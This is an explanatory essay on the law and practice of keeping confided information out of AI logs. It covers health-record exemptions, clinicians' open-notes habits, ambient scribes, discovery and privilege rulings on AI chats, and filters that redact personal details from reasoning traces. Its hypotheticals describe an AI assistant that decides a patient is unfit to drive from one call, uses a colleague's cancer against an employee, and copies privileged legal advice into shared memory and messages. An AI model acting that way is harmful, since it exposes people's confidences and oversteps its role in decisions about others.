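Schedule 3 of the Act also exempts health information if disclosing it would be likely to cause serious harm to the physical or mental health of the patient or another person. An organisation that is not a health professional can use this exemption only after getting an opinion from an appropriate health professional, normally within the previous six months, so an AI assistant could not apply it by itself. The exemption is wider than the American grounds in one respect, because a British clinic may consider serious harm to Frank's mental health, whereas a US clinic may withhold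 information from him for his own sake only if disclosure endangers his life or physical safety.

The British Act also protects some of what children tell doctors in confidence. If a parent asks for a child's health record, the clinic may withhold what the child said expecting that this parent would not see it. In the United States, whether a clinic may do this depends largely on state law, and Arvisais-Anhalt and colleagues count 56 sets of rules across the states and territories.

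### What clinicians leave out

Before clinics had AI assistants, doctors and nurses already had to decide what to write in notes that patients could read. Researchers call giving patients online access to their clinical notes "open notes". Much of the work on secrets concerns mental health care, where relatives' accounts can matter a great deal.

The Swedish region of Skåne opened its adult psychiatric notes to patients in October 2015. Petersson and Erlingsdóttir (2018), in *Open Notes in Swedish Psychiatric Care (Part 2)*, surveyed staff 18 months later, and 22 per cent said they had become less candid in their notes. Among doctors it was 38 per cent, and among psychologists 62 per cent. Before the change, about 60 per cent of each group had worried that this would happen, so only the doctors had overestimated the effect. Only 28 per cent of the staff replied, and the researchers did not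 check their answers against the notes.

Swedish law lets a provider withhold an entry if reading it could lead the patient to endanger someone it mentions, such as a relative. Staff used to check for this when a patient ordered a paper copy. Now they have to check every time they write, because the patient can read the entry at once. Only 35 per cent of respondents said they did so, and 6 per cent used the template that hides an entry from the patient. Some of the rest may have had nothing that needed hiding, but some may have left a sentence out because that is quicker than finding the right template.

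*A Theoretical Twist on the Transparency of Open Notes* (Erlingsdóttir, Petersson and Jonnergård, 2019) analyses 1,554 free-text answers from staff, written before and after the change. Concern about what relatives had said came up only afterwards. One respondent had become less candid about what relatives said, and called this a big problem because it was "important information that otherwise falls out of the system".

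Many staff had never met a patient who mentioned reading the notes, so Erlingsdóttir and colleagues attribute the changes more to the possibility that someone might read the notes than to anything patients did.

Making a detail vague is a milder alternative to leaving it out. In *Impact on patient-provider relationship and documentation practices when mental health patients access* (Zanaboni, Kristiansen and colleagues, 2022), a Norwegian clinician explained that a note should place abuse "in the family" rather than name a stepfather as the abuser. *Patient-Accessible Electronic Health Records and Information Practices in Mental Health Care Contexts* (Kariotis, Prictor and colleagues, 2025), a review of 66 studies, describes another technique. Some clinicians recorded the safety plan they had made with the patient instead of specific acts of domestic violence, and a colleague could infer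 from the plan what had been left out.

The review also found that some clinicians kept unofficial records outside the main system, where colleagues might never see them. It did not rate the quality of the studies it covered. Its passage on information from relatives is based on the Swedish comments and the Norwegian interviews, so the evidence about relatives' secrets is much narrower than the evidence that clinicians write less once patients can read their notes.

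*Changes in Documentation After Implementing Open Notes in Mental Health Care* (Meier-Diedrich, Blease and colleagues, 2025) compared 453 notes that clinicians wrote before patients had access with 423 written afterwards, all about the same 97 patients at three German clinics. Raters scored each note for 16 features of its language, on a scale from 1 (absent) to 3 (present). The average score for demeaning language fell from 1.60 to 1.21, and the average for comprehensible language rose from 2.47 to 2.73. Eleven of the 16 features changed by a statistically significant amount, mostly in ways a patient would welcome.

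The scores measured style, so they cannot show whether facts were left out. In interviews, all ten clinicians said the content had stayed the same, at least to some degree. But some also described omitting violence or abuse, or mentioning it only in general terms, and six had considered that relatives or other "secret readers" might see the notes.

The study's design helps explain how both could be true. The earlier notes came from the clinics' internal system and the later ones from a separate patient portal. Clinicians still wrote their usual internal notes, and could paste them into the portal or adapt them for the patient. A fact missing from the portal may therefore still be in the internal record. For the same reason, the study cannot show whether the internal notes became kinder or vaguer.

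Zanaboni and colleagues' interviews in Norway provide some evidence against the more negative findings. The 16 clinicians, from two outpatient clinics, said they normally left nothing out except uncertain ideas and a few items such as IQ results. They rarely blocked a patient's access. Many had become more careful about relatives, but some said they had always written with the patient in mind, so online access may not have caused the change. However, all the clinicians worked at a single institution, and some said they did not treat the most difficult patients.

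### Why an AI log is different

A doctor who expects Frank to read the record might write "family has raised concerns" or nothing. An assistant will probably write far more, because models readily copy private details into their traces. The log of Ruth's call may contain her name, her exact words and the assistant's guess about how much Frank drinks.

The open-notes studies are a better guide to how the people who run the assistant might behave. A clinic manager who learns that patients can demand the log has the same motive as the Swedish psychologists, and could switch off the reasoning trace, delete it after a day, or keep a second, unofficial log. Each choice would protect Ruth, but an auditor could no longer see why the assistant called Frank unfit to drive. No study of clinicians measures how often clinics do this with AI logs, so this is an inference from how people behave when their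 notes get new readers.

Vague notes are also a bigger problem when software writes them. If a doctor writes "family has raised concerns," a colleague can ask the doctor what the family said. If an AI assistant writes the same phrase and the clinic deletes its record of the call, only Ruth remembers the conversation, and the note may not identify her.

The clinicians' habit of recording the plan and leaving out the disclosure would suit an AI assistant well. The assistant could write "ask about alcohol and driving at next visit" in Frank's main record and store Ruth's message in a restricted entry that only his doctor and an auditor can open. A doctor can act on the plan, and it reveals little if the clinic puts the same line in many patients' records. If Ruth had said that Frank was about to drive drunk, a doctor would have to respond immediately, but even then the assistant would not need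 to put her words where Frank could read them.

This arrangement would also correct the assistant's real mistake, which was to make a finding about Frank's fitness to drive from one phone call. Software should follow the same rule as the German clinicians who discussed a suspected diagnosis with the patient before writing it down.

### AI tools that listen to consultations

Ruth might go with Frank to his appointment instead of phoning the clinic, and speak while an AI tool is recording. These tools, often called ambient scribes, transcribe the conversation and draft the doctor's note from it.

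Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, studied 17 family doctors in the Toronto area who had used ambient scribes. In late 2024, they watched five of the doctors at work and had the other twelve demonstrate how they used the software, then interviewed them all. Ten doctors described notes containing things that did not belong there. In one case, a man mentioned during his appointment that his wife's leg hurt too, and the tool added this to his note. The researchers also saw tools record patients' casual remarks about family members as clinical findings.

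Such errors can occur even when the transcript is good. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a 2026 review of the technology, explains that a tool can preserve the words but assign them to the wrong speaker, or record a family's medical history as the patient's own. The note may still read naturally, which makes the error hard to spot. If Ruth said at the appointment, "I was drinking too much last year," the tool might write that Frank was, turning what she confided into a false statement about him.

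Consent is simplest when everyone is in the room from the start. In the pilot described in *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden* (2025), clinicians confirmed consent with the patient and anyone else present before recording. Intensive-care staff interviewed for *Clinician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes in the Intensive Care Unit* (2026) expected more difficulty, because relatives may walk in halfway through a discussion. Neither arrangement includes asking absent relatives whom the patient talks about. A relative who agrees to be recorded has also not necessarily agreed to let the patient read what she says after he leaves the room.

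If Ruth stays behind when Frank leaves and the doctor promises her "this is between us" with the tool still running, the software records both the promise and the secret, and may draft a note that goes to Frank's phone that evening. The transcript would be excellent proof that the clinic may withhold her words, but that only helps if somebody stops the note before it is sent. It would be safer for the doctor to end the recording when Frank leaves and write up Ruth's remarks separately.

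Some of the Toronto doctors already kept sensitive matters away from the tool. They switched it off when a patient asked, or did not propose using it for the first time at a very sensitive appointment. One added a comment about a patient's severe health anxiety only after the patient had left. But five of the 17 said they remembered less about their patients when the tool took the notes. If a clinic deletes the recording and relies on the doctor to remember who said what, the doctor may therefore remember less than before.

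That matters most when the tool has made a mistake. Suppose it attributes Ruth's drinking to Frank, and the clinic marks the entry as confidential information from a relative. Frank cannot see the entry, so he cannot object to it, and Ruth has no reason to correct it because she believes she spoke only about herself. The doctor could discover the error by asking either of them directly, and should do so before anyone tells Frank he is unfit to drive.

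## Privileged conversations and demands from courts

The rule that lets a US clinic withhold Ruth's message from Frank does not let it withhold the message from a court. If Frank hit a cyclist and the cyclist sued him, HIPAA would allow the clinic to disclose the message on a judge's order. Withholding evidence that a court demands normally requires a privilege, a rule that keeps certain communications secret even when they would help decide the case.

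Suppose Tom and Priya's firm is in New York, and Tom sues it for discriminating against men who care for their parents. In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery. Tom's lawyer asks for the log of the refusal, including the reasoning trace that mentions Priya's cancer. The firm may owe Priya a duty of confidence, but that duty alone does not entitle it to withhold the log.

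### What privilege protects

The table sets out the main protections in US federal law next to the duty of confidence.

| Protection | Who holds it | What it covers | What can defeat it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lawyer and client | The client | Confidential communications made to get or give legal advice | The client shares them with an outsider |
| Therapist and patient | The patient | Confidential communications with a licensed therapist during diagnosis or treatment | The patient shares them, or relies on them in a lawsuit |
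| Work product | The party preparing a case, and its lawyer | Material prepared because of expected litigation | Disclosure to the opponent or in a way likely to reach it, or the opponent's "substantial need" for the material |
| Duty of confidence | The person who confided | Information given in confidence | A court order |

A privilege covers what people said to each other, not the facts they discussed. If Priya told her own lawyer about her cancer, Tom could not demand to know what they said, but he could still ask the firm whether Priya was ill.

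The US Supreme Court recognised the therapist's privilege in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), which protected a police officer's counselling sessions with a social worker after a fatal shooting. The court reasoned that without the privilege, people would say less in therapy and much of the evidence would never exist. This rule does not protect an employee who tells a chatbot about depression, because a chatbot is not a licensed therapist. A therapist who uses an AI scribe is in a better position, since the privilege covers the session and its notes, but sharing the transcript with other people could still put that protection at risk.

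English law protects legal advice and material prepared for litigation but has no privilege for therapists. Judges can still protect confidential information that isn't privileged. In *Science Research Council v Nassé* (1979), employees who alleged discrimination wanted to see confidential reports on their colleagues. The House of Lords held that confidentiality alone did not justify withholding the reports, but that the tribunal should read them itself and order disclosure only if a fair hearing required it.

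### Bradley Heppner's notes

Bradley Heppner, an American financial executive, learned in 2025 that he was the target of a fraud investigation. He used Claude, without his lawyers suggesting it, to write reports on what he might argue in his defence, and later shared the reports with them. FBI agents who searched his home that November seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges. The government agreed not to read them until the judge decided whether they were privileged. *What You Tell Your AI Could End Up In Court* (Arshad, 2026) describes the ruling that followed as an order to hand over the notes, but the government already had them.

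The judge ruled on 10 February 2026 that they were not, and gave his reasons a week later. Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, found that the exchanges failed at least two of the three tests for lawyer-client privilege:

- **They were not between a client and a lawyer.** Claude is not a lawyer, and Rakoff thought that this alone settled the claim.
- **They were not confidential.** Anthropic's privacy policy said that it collected users' inputs and Claude's outputs, trained on them and might disclose them to third parties, including regulators, even without a subpoena.
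- **Heppner was not seeking legal advice from Claude.** Rakoff called this a closer question, because Heppner meant to talk to his lawyers afterwards. But they had not told him to use Claude, and Claude itself disclaims giving legal advice.

Sending the notes to his lawyers later did not make them privileged. Heppner had also typed in things his lawyers had told him, and Rakoff held that doing so waived any privilege in that information.

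The work product claim failed because Heppner had written the notes on his own initiative and they did not reflect his lawyers' strategy at the time. Rakoff read the doctrine as protecting a lawyer's thinking. He allowed that Claude might have counted as something like a lawyer's agent if the lawyers had directed Heppner to use it.

The reasoning about confidentiality depends heavily on the contract. A firm whose contract forbids its AI vendor to train on its data or share it has a better argument than Heppner had, but it would still have to explain how a conversation with software can count as a conversation with a lawyer.

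### Courts that protected AI conversations

On the day Rakoff ruled, a judge in Michigan reached the opposite result on work product. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a woman representing herself had used AI tools to prepare her case, and her opponents wanted the records. According to Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes*, the judge wrote that such programs "are tools, not persons". He thought that if uploading information waived the protection, hardly any modern way of drafting documents would preserve it.

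Archie Morgan, who was suing his former employer for race discrimination, also had no lawyer. Dominguez Braswell (2026), in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, wrote that the federal rule for civil cases protects material prepared by a party as well as by a lawyer. She compared chatbots to Gmail, which also stores private messages on a company's computers. She added that a party normally loses work product protection only by disclosing the material to an opponent or making it much more likely that the opponent will get it. Morgan still had to name any AI tool he had put the employer's confidential documents into.

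In New York, the plaintiffs in a business dispute subpoenaed OpenAI directly for the prompts, uploads and outputs that John Recchio, a defendant without a lawyer, had used in the case. In *Assini v Hayward*, Fischer (2026) followed the reasoning in Morgan's case and cancelled the subpoena.

Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?* counts at least eight rulings in roughly four months, none yet reviewed on appeal. It suggests that the outcome depends on whether the person using the AI is also acting as the advocate. That explains most of the cases, but not *Tate Group*, in which a Texas court protected most of the ChatGPT conversations of a company principal who was neither a lawyer nor representing himself. The wording of the local rule seems a better explanation. Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs From Discovery* (2026) explains that the Texas rule covers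 preparation by a party, even if no lawyer is involved. The federal civil rule has similar wording, which may be why McGuireWoods, in *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026), found Rakoff's ruling on work product surprising.

These decisions would protect Priya only if her information happened to appear in material prepared for a lawsuit. If Tom discussed her absences with ChatGPT while preparing his lawsuit, the firm probably could not make him hand over that chat. But nobody was preparing for litigation when Priya told the assistant about her treatment, and the assistant refused Tom's leave in the ordinary course of business. If the firm's lawyers later had the assistant analyse its own log for the defence, the analysis might be work product, but the log itself would not be.

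An auditor who testifies as an expert has even less protection. In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil*, a magistrate judge ordered a party to produce the prompts its expert had used to pick documents for her report, because they were part of her method. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports that a district judge has held that prompts used in this way are part of the basis for an expert's opinions. In that case, nobody had kept a complete record of the prompts. If Tom's expert asked an AI tool to "find every refusal linked to Priya's cancer", both sides could therefore obtain the prompt.

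### How a lawyer's email spreads through a log

Heppner typed his lawyers' advice into Claude himself. An agent connected to a mailbox can copy legal advice without anyone deciding to share it. Suppose the firm's lawyer writes to Helen, the HR manager: "Tom will probably win. The assistant used Priya's cancer against him and never asked her. Offer him the leave." The email is privileged. Helen then asks the assistant to draft the spring rota:

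1. The assistant searches her mailbox for Tom's dates, and the log stores the whole email as a tool result.
2. It writes in its reasoning trace, "We expect to lose Tom's claim, so plan for him to be away."
3. It saves "Tom probably away from February, see legal advice" to the memory it uses for all staff.
4. It tells the site supervisor, "Plan without Tom. We expect to lose his claim about Priya's cancer."

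The advice now exists in five places. Before a firm hands over documents, its lawyers usually look for privileged ones by searching for lawyers' names and email addresses. That search would find the email and the tool result but miss the reasoning trace and the message to the supervisor, which contain the lawyer's opinion without the lawyer's name.

Tom's lawyer could also argue that the firm gave up its privilege by including the legal advice in the message. US courts generally let a company share such advice with employees who need it for their work, but the supervisor needed only the dates. The argument would be much stronger if the supervisor forwarded the message to a subcontractor.

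It is less clear whether the firm loses its privilege just because the agent's vendor processes the email. Rakoff treated typing advice into Claude like telling any other outsider. A recent Kansas ruling suggests that the firm could not avoid this reasoning by saying it never typed anything in. Alan Tillman, who is representing himself in a trademark case brought by Airbnb, let OpenAI's Codex agent open a folder on his hard drive that held Airbnb's confidential files. Tillman argued that he had uploaded nothing (Robinson, 2026, *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*), but on 2 December 2026 the judge held that giving the agent access amounted to submitting the files to it.

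The Kansas ruling interprets the wording of one court order and does not deal with privilege. But combined with Rakoff's reasoning, it would put at risk every email to or from a lawyer in a mailbox an agent can read. Courts would probably not go that far where the vendor has promised confidentiality, because companies already store their legal email with outside providers. The firm could avoid the argument by blocking the assistant from messages to and from its lawyers.

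Even if the firm's privilege survives, it does not belong to Priya. The firm might choose to disclose the email to show that it took legal advice and acted on it. That would also reveal her cancer, and she could not use the privilege to stop the disclosure.

### When an AI notetaker joins the meeting

Priya could lose control of her words in the same way by speaking to the firm's lawyer directly. Suppose the lawyer interviews her by video about Tom's claim, and an AI notetaker joins because Helen has set it to join every meeting in her calendar. Under *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), attorney-client privilege can cover interviews with employees, but the company holds it. A careful lawyer therefore warns employees at the start that the company may later disclose what they say.

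Without a recording, the lawyer might write "P. unavailable for health reasons", but the notetaker stores Priya's exact words, including the name of her illness and whom she has told. If it emails its summary to everyone on the invitation, a recruitment consultant who never attended may receive it. The firm would then have shared privileged material with an outsider and broken Priya's confidence.

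Rakoff's comment about tools used at a lawyer's direction suggests it is safer for the lawyer to choose the notetaker, check the vendor's terms and limit who gets the transcript. The lawyer should also switch the notetaker off when the interview ends. If it keeps running while Helen and Priya discuss holidays, the recording will mix privileged and ordinary conversation, and somebody will have to separate them later.

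If the lawyer-client privilege fails, a transcript may also be easier for Tom to get than handwritten notes, because courts give the strongest work product protection to a lawyer's own impressions. A word-for-word transcript contains few of those.

### Twenty million chats from people outside the case

In 2025, the copyright litigation against OpenAI in New York showed how courts treat people who have confided in an AI and have no part in the lawsuit. The *New York Times* and other news publishers wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. The main orders were these:

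| Date | Order |
| --- | --- |
| 13 May 2025 | OpenAI must keep output logs it would otherwise delete, including chats that users have deleted |
| 26 June 2025 | The district judge upholds the duty to keep them |
| 7 November 2025 | OpenAI must give the publishers 20 million de-identified chats from consumer ChatGPT accounts |
| 3 December 2025 | The magistrate judge refuses to reconsider |
| 5 January 2026 | The district judge upholds the handover |
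| 9 March 2026 | OpenAI must hand over 88 million more logs |

The May 2025 order required OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" the data, a requirement Wang (2025) restated in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* when she refused to reconsider the order three days later. The order did not give the chats to the publishers, but it overrode users' choice to delete them. OpenAI did not tell users until 5 June, according to VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order*. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reported that the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order and thought it permissible to infer that some users would want to delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. OpenAI's duty to save newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, but it had to keep those it had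 already saved.

In their dispute with OpenAI over access to chats, the publishers first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion, then asked for 120 million, and finally accepted 20 million. OpenAI understood that it would search this sample and produce only what was relevant, but in October 2025 the publishers demanded all 20 million chats.

In its objections that December, OpenAI (2025) argued that the users had no stake in the case and no chance to object. De-identification removed names, contact details and identifying numbers, but not private details about finances or immigration status. OpenAI proposed searching for chats connected with the publishers' work. The publishers and their expert had estimated that such chats made up 0.001 to 0.006 per cent of ChatGPT conversations, which would be 200 to 1,200 chats in a typical sample of 20 million. OpenAI also complained that the court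 had refused to make the *Times* produce its own chat logs.

News Plaintiffs (2025), a letter from the publishers to the court, called OpenAI's concern for privacy "simply a pretext" for withholding evidence. The publishers also had a good argument against the proposed search: OpenAI says its use of their articles was fair, and chats unrelated to journalism can help show what people use ChatGPT for. Wang accepted that the chats were relevant for that reason.

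*When Chats Become Evidence* (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2026) reports that Wang thought three safeguards protected users well enough: the reduction from tens of billions of chats to 20 million, the de-identification, and an existing order restricting what the parties could do with the evidence. *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (MLex, 2026) quotes Stein as agreeing that she had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) reports that when Wang ordered another 88 million chats two months later, the parties had yet to discuss the privacy safeguards.

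Reducing the number of chats in the sample helps only the users whose chats are left out. Rakoff cited Stein's order for the view that users have no substantial privacy interest in conversations they "voluntarily disclosed" to the platform. Whatever its merits for users, this reasoning does not apply to the people they talk about. If Priya's manager had asked ChatGPT how to handle her cancer treatment, the manager, not Priya, would have chosen to disclose the illness to OpenAI.

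In Tom's lawsuit, Priya would be one person rather than one of millions, but the firm still might not tell her about his request. The federal rules let a party or the person who receives a demand for documents ask for a protective order. Priya is neither, since Tom wants the log from the firm. A judge can issue an order to protect her, but to request one she would have to learn of Tom's request in time and probably ask to join the case for that purpose. She also cannot count on the firm to defend her privacy, because her illness helps explain the refusal and the firm may want the jury to hear about it.

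### Chats that reached open court

A Washington Post review found chatbot logs cited in 12 court cases over two years. In *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*, Waldvogel and De Vynck (2026) caution that the total is hard to know because police and lawyers do not have to present everything they obtain. Many of the transcripts came from users' own devices, according to a companion article in the Daily Herald, *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations*. A defence lawyer told the Post that people usually agree when police ask to search their phones. A company's promise to delete chats from its servers does not cover copies on a phone.

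Most of the people in the reported cases were suspects or parties to a lawsuit, but their chats also contained other people's words. A teenager identified as R.K.C., who was suing social media companies over harm to his mental health, had asked ChatGPT what his father meant by a remark about a million-dollar settlement. The companies' lawyers put his chats, including his father's remark, in the public record.

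The review also shows why courts want this evidence. A Michigan tyre salesman whose former employer was suing him asked ChatGPT whether Yahoo could recover an email he had deleted. The judge treated his conduct as compelling evidence that he had deliberately withheld information, and ordered him to pay some of the employer's legal fees.

Requests to the vendor are still rare compared with the number of users, but they are growing. OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts to governments and police in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier.

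### What a judge can do for Priya

A judge who wants to protect Priya can begin by narrowing Tom's request. His lawyer may need the six log entries about the refusal and the outcomes of similar requests, but not a year of transcripts. Narrowing the request is the best protection for most of the firm's employees, because passages that never leave the firm can't be leaked. It does little for Priya, whose illness appears in two of the six entries. Judges also don't have to choose the narrowest search available. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* notes that Wang rejected OpenAI's plan to search for the relevant chats.

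The judge could next read the disputed entries in private, as EU regulators and courts can when someone asks for the reasons behind a decision. The Texas judge in *Tate Group* did this with the ChatGPT conversations before deciding which to protect. In Tom's case, the judge could order the firm to admit, without revealing Priya's illness, that its assistant never asked her whether she could cover. But private review takes time, so it could never work for 20 million chats. The judge would also hear only the firm's view of Priya's interests unless somebody invited her to give her own.

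If Tom's side has to see the entries, a protective order can limit who reads them and what those readers may do with them. The most useful version for Priya would let Tom's lawyer read about her illness but forbid the lawyer to tell Tom. That wouldn't work if Tom represented himself, because he would read the entries as his own lawyer. The order would also protect Priya less at trial, where evidence is normally public and a judge needs stronger reasons to keep it secret.

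Protective orders now have to cover AI tools too. Otherwise Tom's lawyer could upload the firm's log to a chatbot, and a second vendor would have what Priya said in confidence. In Morgan's case, Dominguez Braswell banned the parties from putting confidential documents into any AI tool unless a contract barred the provider from training on them or disclosing them unnecessarily, and required it to delete them on request. She acknowledged that this would rule out most cheap tools and put people without lawyers at a disadvantage. Baker Donelson reports that the court in *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals* kept even non-confidential evidence out of open AI tools, partly because nobody can practically recover data once a model has trained on it.

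Redaction can remove Priya's diagnosis from the copy that Tom receives. The judge might replace "in cancer treatment until May" with "believed unavailable", which still shows the assistant's mistake. Removing only her name would not hide her from Tom, and de-identification is also limited more generally when a record tells somebody's story.

The remaining tool deals with mistakes, such as the firm accidentally sending Tom's lawyer the assistant's copy of the legal advice. Under the federal rules, the firm can notify the lawyer, who must promptly return, destroy or set aside the document and may not use it until the judge rules on the privilege. The mistake does not waive the privilege if the firm took reasonable steps to prevent it and acted promptly to correct it. The parties can also ask the judge to order in advance that disclosure in the case will not waive privilege.

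These rules would protect the mention of Priya's illness in the lawyer's email, but not in the memory entry, which was never privileged. To protect the entry, she would need a protective order that also covered confidential material sent by mistake. Even a cooperative recipient may be unable to return everything. When Airbnb wanted assurance that Tillman could delete its files, he said he could clear his own folder but could not certify what the AI provider kept in its backups.

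### A privilege for conversations with AI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, began calling for a legal "AI privilege" in 2025, during the dispute over deleted chats. Waldvogel and De Vynck quote his argument that society already protects what people tell doctors and lawyers, and that people increasingly take the same questions to AI.

There is a good case for some protection. People who cannot afford a lawyer may have no other way to test a legal argument in private, and a rule that protects only people with lawyers favours those with money. Dominguez Braswell's ruling describes how AI products "simulate empathy, foster trust" and invite people to disclose sensitive information, though it does not propose a new privilege. It seems harsh for a court to treat users as having knowingly told an outsider when the product encouraged them to trust it.

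In *Against an AI Privilege*, which Rakoff quoted in Heppner's case, the law professor Ira Robbins argues that recognised privileges depend on "a trusting human relationship", such as one with a licensed professional who owes duties to the client and can face discipline. An AI vendor has no comparable professional obligations. OpenAI scans conversations for signs of danger and may report users to the police. Lawyers and therapists sometimes disclose threats too, but professional rules govern when they may do so.

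The reasoning in *Jaffee* is also harder to apply to chatbots. The Supreme Court thought patients would keep quiet without a privilege, but people already tell chatbots about their health and money even though they doubt their chats will stay private. A new privilege might therefore keep a good deal of evidence from courts without leading people to confide much more. It might still help the people who now stay silent, but they are hard to count.

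Altman's company would benefit as well, because a broad privilege could give it grounds to withhold logs in lawsuits over its own conduct. That interest justifies examining the proposal carefully but doesn't justify dismissing it. Laura Abelson, a law professor who specialises in evidence, thinks courts are very unlikely to recognise such a privilege without legislation.

A legislature would have to decide who holds the privilege. If it belonged to the user, Priya would hold it for what she told the assistant, but her manager would hold it for anything the manager told the assistant about her. The manager could waive it without asking her, just as the firm can waive its privilege in the lawyer's email.

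The legislature would also have to decide which conversations the privilege covers. If it covered everything people type into a workplace assistant, the firm might be unable to show Tom, or even an auditor, the memory entry that decided his request. A narrower privilege could cover people who seek legal or medical help from an AI for themselves, and exclude anything an organisation uses to make decisions about others. Tom could keep his own legal research private and still obtain evidence of why the assistant refused him. The narrower privilege would not protect Priya's message of 12 October, so she would still need the judge to redact it.

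## Removing names and details from transcripts

A judge can redact Priya's illness from six log entries by hand, but a firm that gives an auditor hundreds of transcripts needs software to do it. Such software finds phone numbers more easily than remarks about a colleague's health. Even if it missed nothing, Tom would still know which engineer the record was about.

### From a name to a placeholder

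Automatic redaction usually takes four steps. On the sentence "Priya is in cancer treatment until May, so I can't count on her", they might go like this:

1. The software finds the pieces of text, called spans, that could identify someone or reveal something private. Here these are "Priya", "cancer treatment", "May" and perhaps "her".
2. It classifies them as a name, health information, a date and a clue to the person's sex. The firm's rules then determine which kinds to remove.
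3. It deletes each span or replaces it, either with a label such as [HEALTH] or with something vaguer, such as "spring" for "May".
4. A second program or a person checks the result for anything left over, ideally against a list of staff names.

Pseudonymisation changes the third step. The software replaces "Priya" with a code such as "Engineer B" wherever the name occurs, and a separate file, the key, records who Engineer B is. EU law calls this pseudonymisation only if the organisation keeps the key separately and protects it, so that nobody without the key can trace the codes back to people. If the firm's administrators can open the key from the same screen as the log, the code gives Priya little protection from them.

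The EDPB's guidance on pseudonymisation (2025) gives an example of hospitals that share patient data for research. A data centre gives researchers coded records in a secure system, while a separate trust centre holds the key that matches codes to patients. If someone needs the raw data for a quality check, or to warn a patient about a risk, the trust centre reverses the coding. Tom's firm could copy this by giving its key to the company doctor. An auditor who suspected that the assistant had misread a memory entry could then ask the doctor about only that entry.

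### Five filters and six models

In *Safer Reasoning Traces*, Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026) measured how often personal details reappear when models reason in writing, and how well five filters catch them. They used invented details of 11 types, from names and job titles to credit card numbers. In each run, they gave a model one detail as part of a "simulated study" and then asked for it. In half the runs, they also told the model to think step by step and to return its steps with a final answer. For each type of detail, they ran each of six models 100 times with this instruction and 100 times without it, for a total of 13,200 runs.

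The detail appeared in 52.3 per cent of replies to the plain question and 86.3 per cent of replies with written reasoning. OpenAI's o3 leaked least, but its rate rose from 17 to 64 per cent. Llama 3.3 revealed an email address in one of 100 runs with the plain question and in every run with written reasoning.

These rates are weak evidence of how often an office assistant would reveal a secret unprompted, because the researchers asked for the detail in every run. Some of the increase may also come from the longer prompt, which included a more insistent request for a final answer than the plain question did.

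In a further test on five of the models, Ahrend and colleagues limited the length of the reasoning. Four of the models leaked about as much with 138 tokens as with 1,035. The fifth, o3, leaked in none of its runs at 138 tokens and in 57 per cent of them at 1,035, apparently because the tighter limits often cut it off before it had finished. The firm would therefore probably still need a filter if it shortened the assistant's traces.

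The simplest of the five filters uses rules, such as looking for the @ in an email address. The second is a classifier trained on 2,220 examples to recognise the words that tend to accompany personal details. The third, GLiNER2, is a small language model that searches a text for any category the user specifies, such as "person". The last two are general-purpose models, o4-mini and Claude Opus, which read each reply and decide whether it leaks personal details.

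The table shows each filter's risk-weighted score, from 0 to 1, on each model's replies. Missed leaks and false alarms both lower the score. Compared with names and job titles, phone numbers and birth dates count three times as much, and credit card and social security numbers count nine times as much. The last row gives the unweighted average share of leaks each filter caught.

| Model that wrote the reply | Rules | Classifier | GLiNER2 | o4-mini as judge | Claude Opus as judge |
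| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | **0.637** | 0.118 | 0.619 | 0.393 | 0.256 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.671 | 0.261 | 0.982 | 0.923 | **0.998** |
| Mixtral | 0.694 | 0.500 | 0.962 | 0.761 | **0.995** |
| o3 | 0.674 | 0.442 | **0.933** | 0.876 | 0.666 |
| Claude Opus | 0.421 | 0.377 | **0.668** | 0.490 | 0.566 |
| Qwen3 | 0.696 | 0.163 | 0.882 | 0.652 | **0.964** |
| Average | 0.632 | 0.310 | **0.841** | 0.682 | 0.741 |
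| Share of leaks caught | 41% | 32% | 56% | 49% | **85%** |

No filter worked best for every model. Claude Opus was nearly perfect at filtering Llama's replies but very poor at filtering DeepSeek-R1's, for which simple rules worked best. Ahrend and colleagues suspect that the filters miss details in DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning because they do not recognise the contexts in which those details appear. They recommend combining filters and choosing them to suit the model.

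The weighted score could lead Tom's firm to the wrong choice. GLiNER2 has the best average because it is good at catching card numbers, even though it misses far more leaks overall than Claude Opus. Names and job titles, which would expose Priya, carry the least weight. The study did not test health information. GLiNER2 can take new labels, so the firm could tell it to look for "illness", but would have to test how well that works.

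The filters' task was probably also easier than it would be in an office. The researchers told GLiNER2 and the judges which type of detail to look for, and they counted only exact copies as leaks, so a trace that changed "cancer treatment" to "her chemo" would not have counted.

### The chance of a clean transcript

A filter that catches 95 per cent of mentions is still likely to miss at least one in a long transcript. If a transcript mentions Priya or her illness 40 times, and the filter has an independent 95 per cent chance of catching each mention, the chance that it catches all of them is 0.95 to the power 40, or about 13 per cent.

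| Share of mentions caught | Average number missed out of 40 | Chance that none slips through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 4 | 1.5% |
| 95% | 2 | 13% |
| 99% | 0.4 | 67% |
| 99.9% | 0.04 | 96% |

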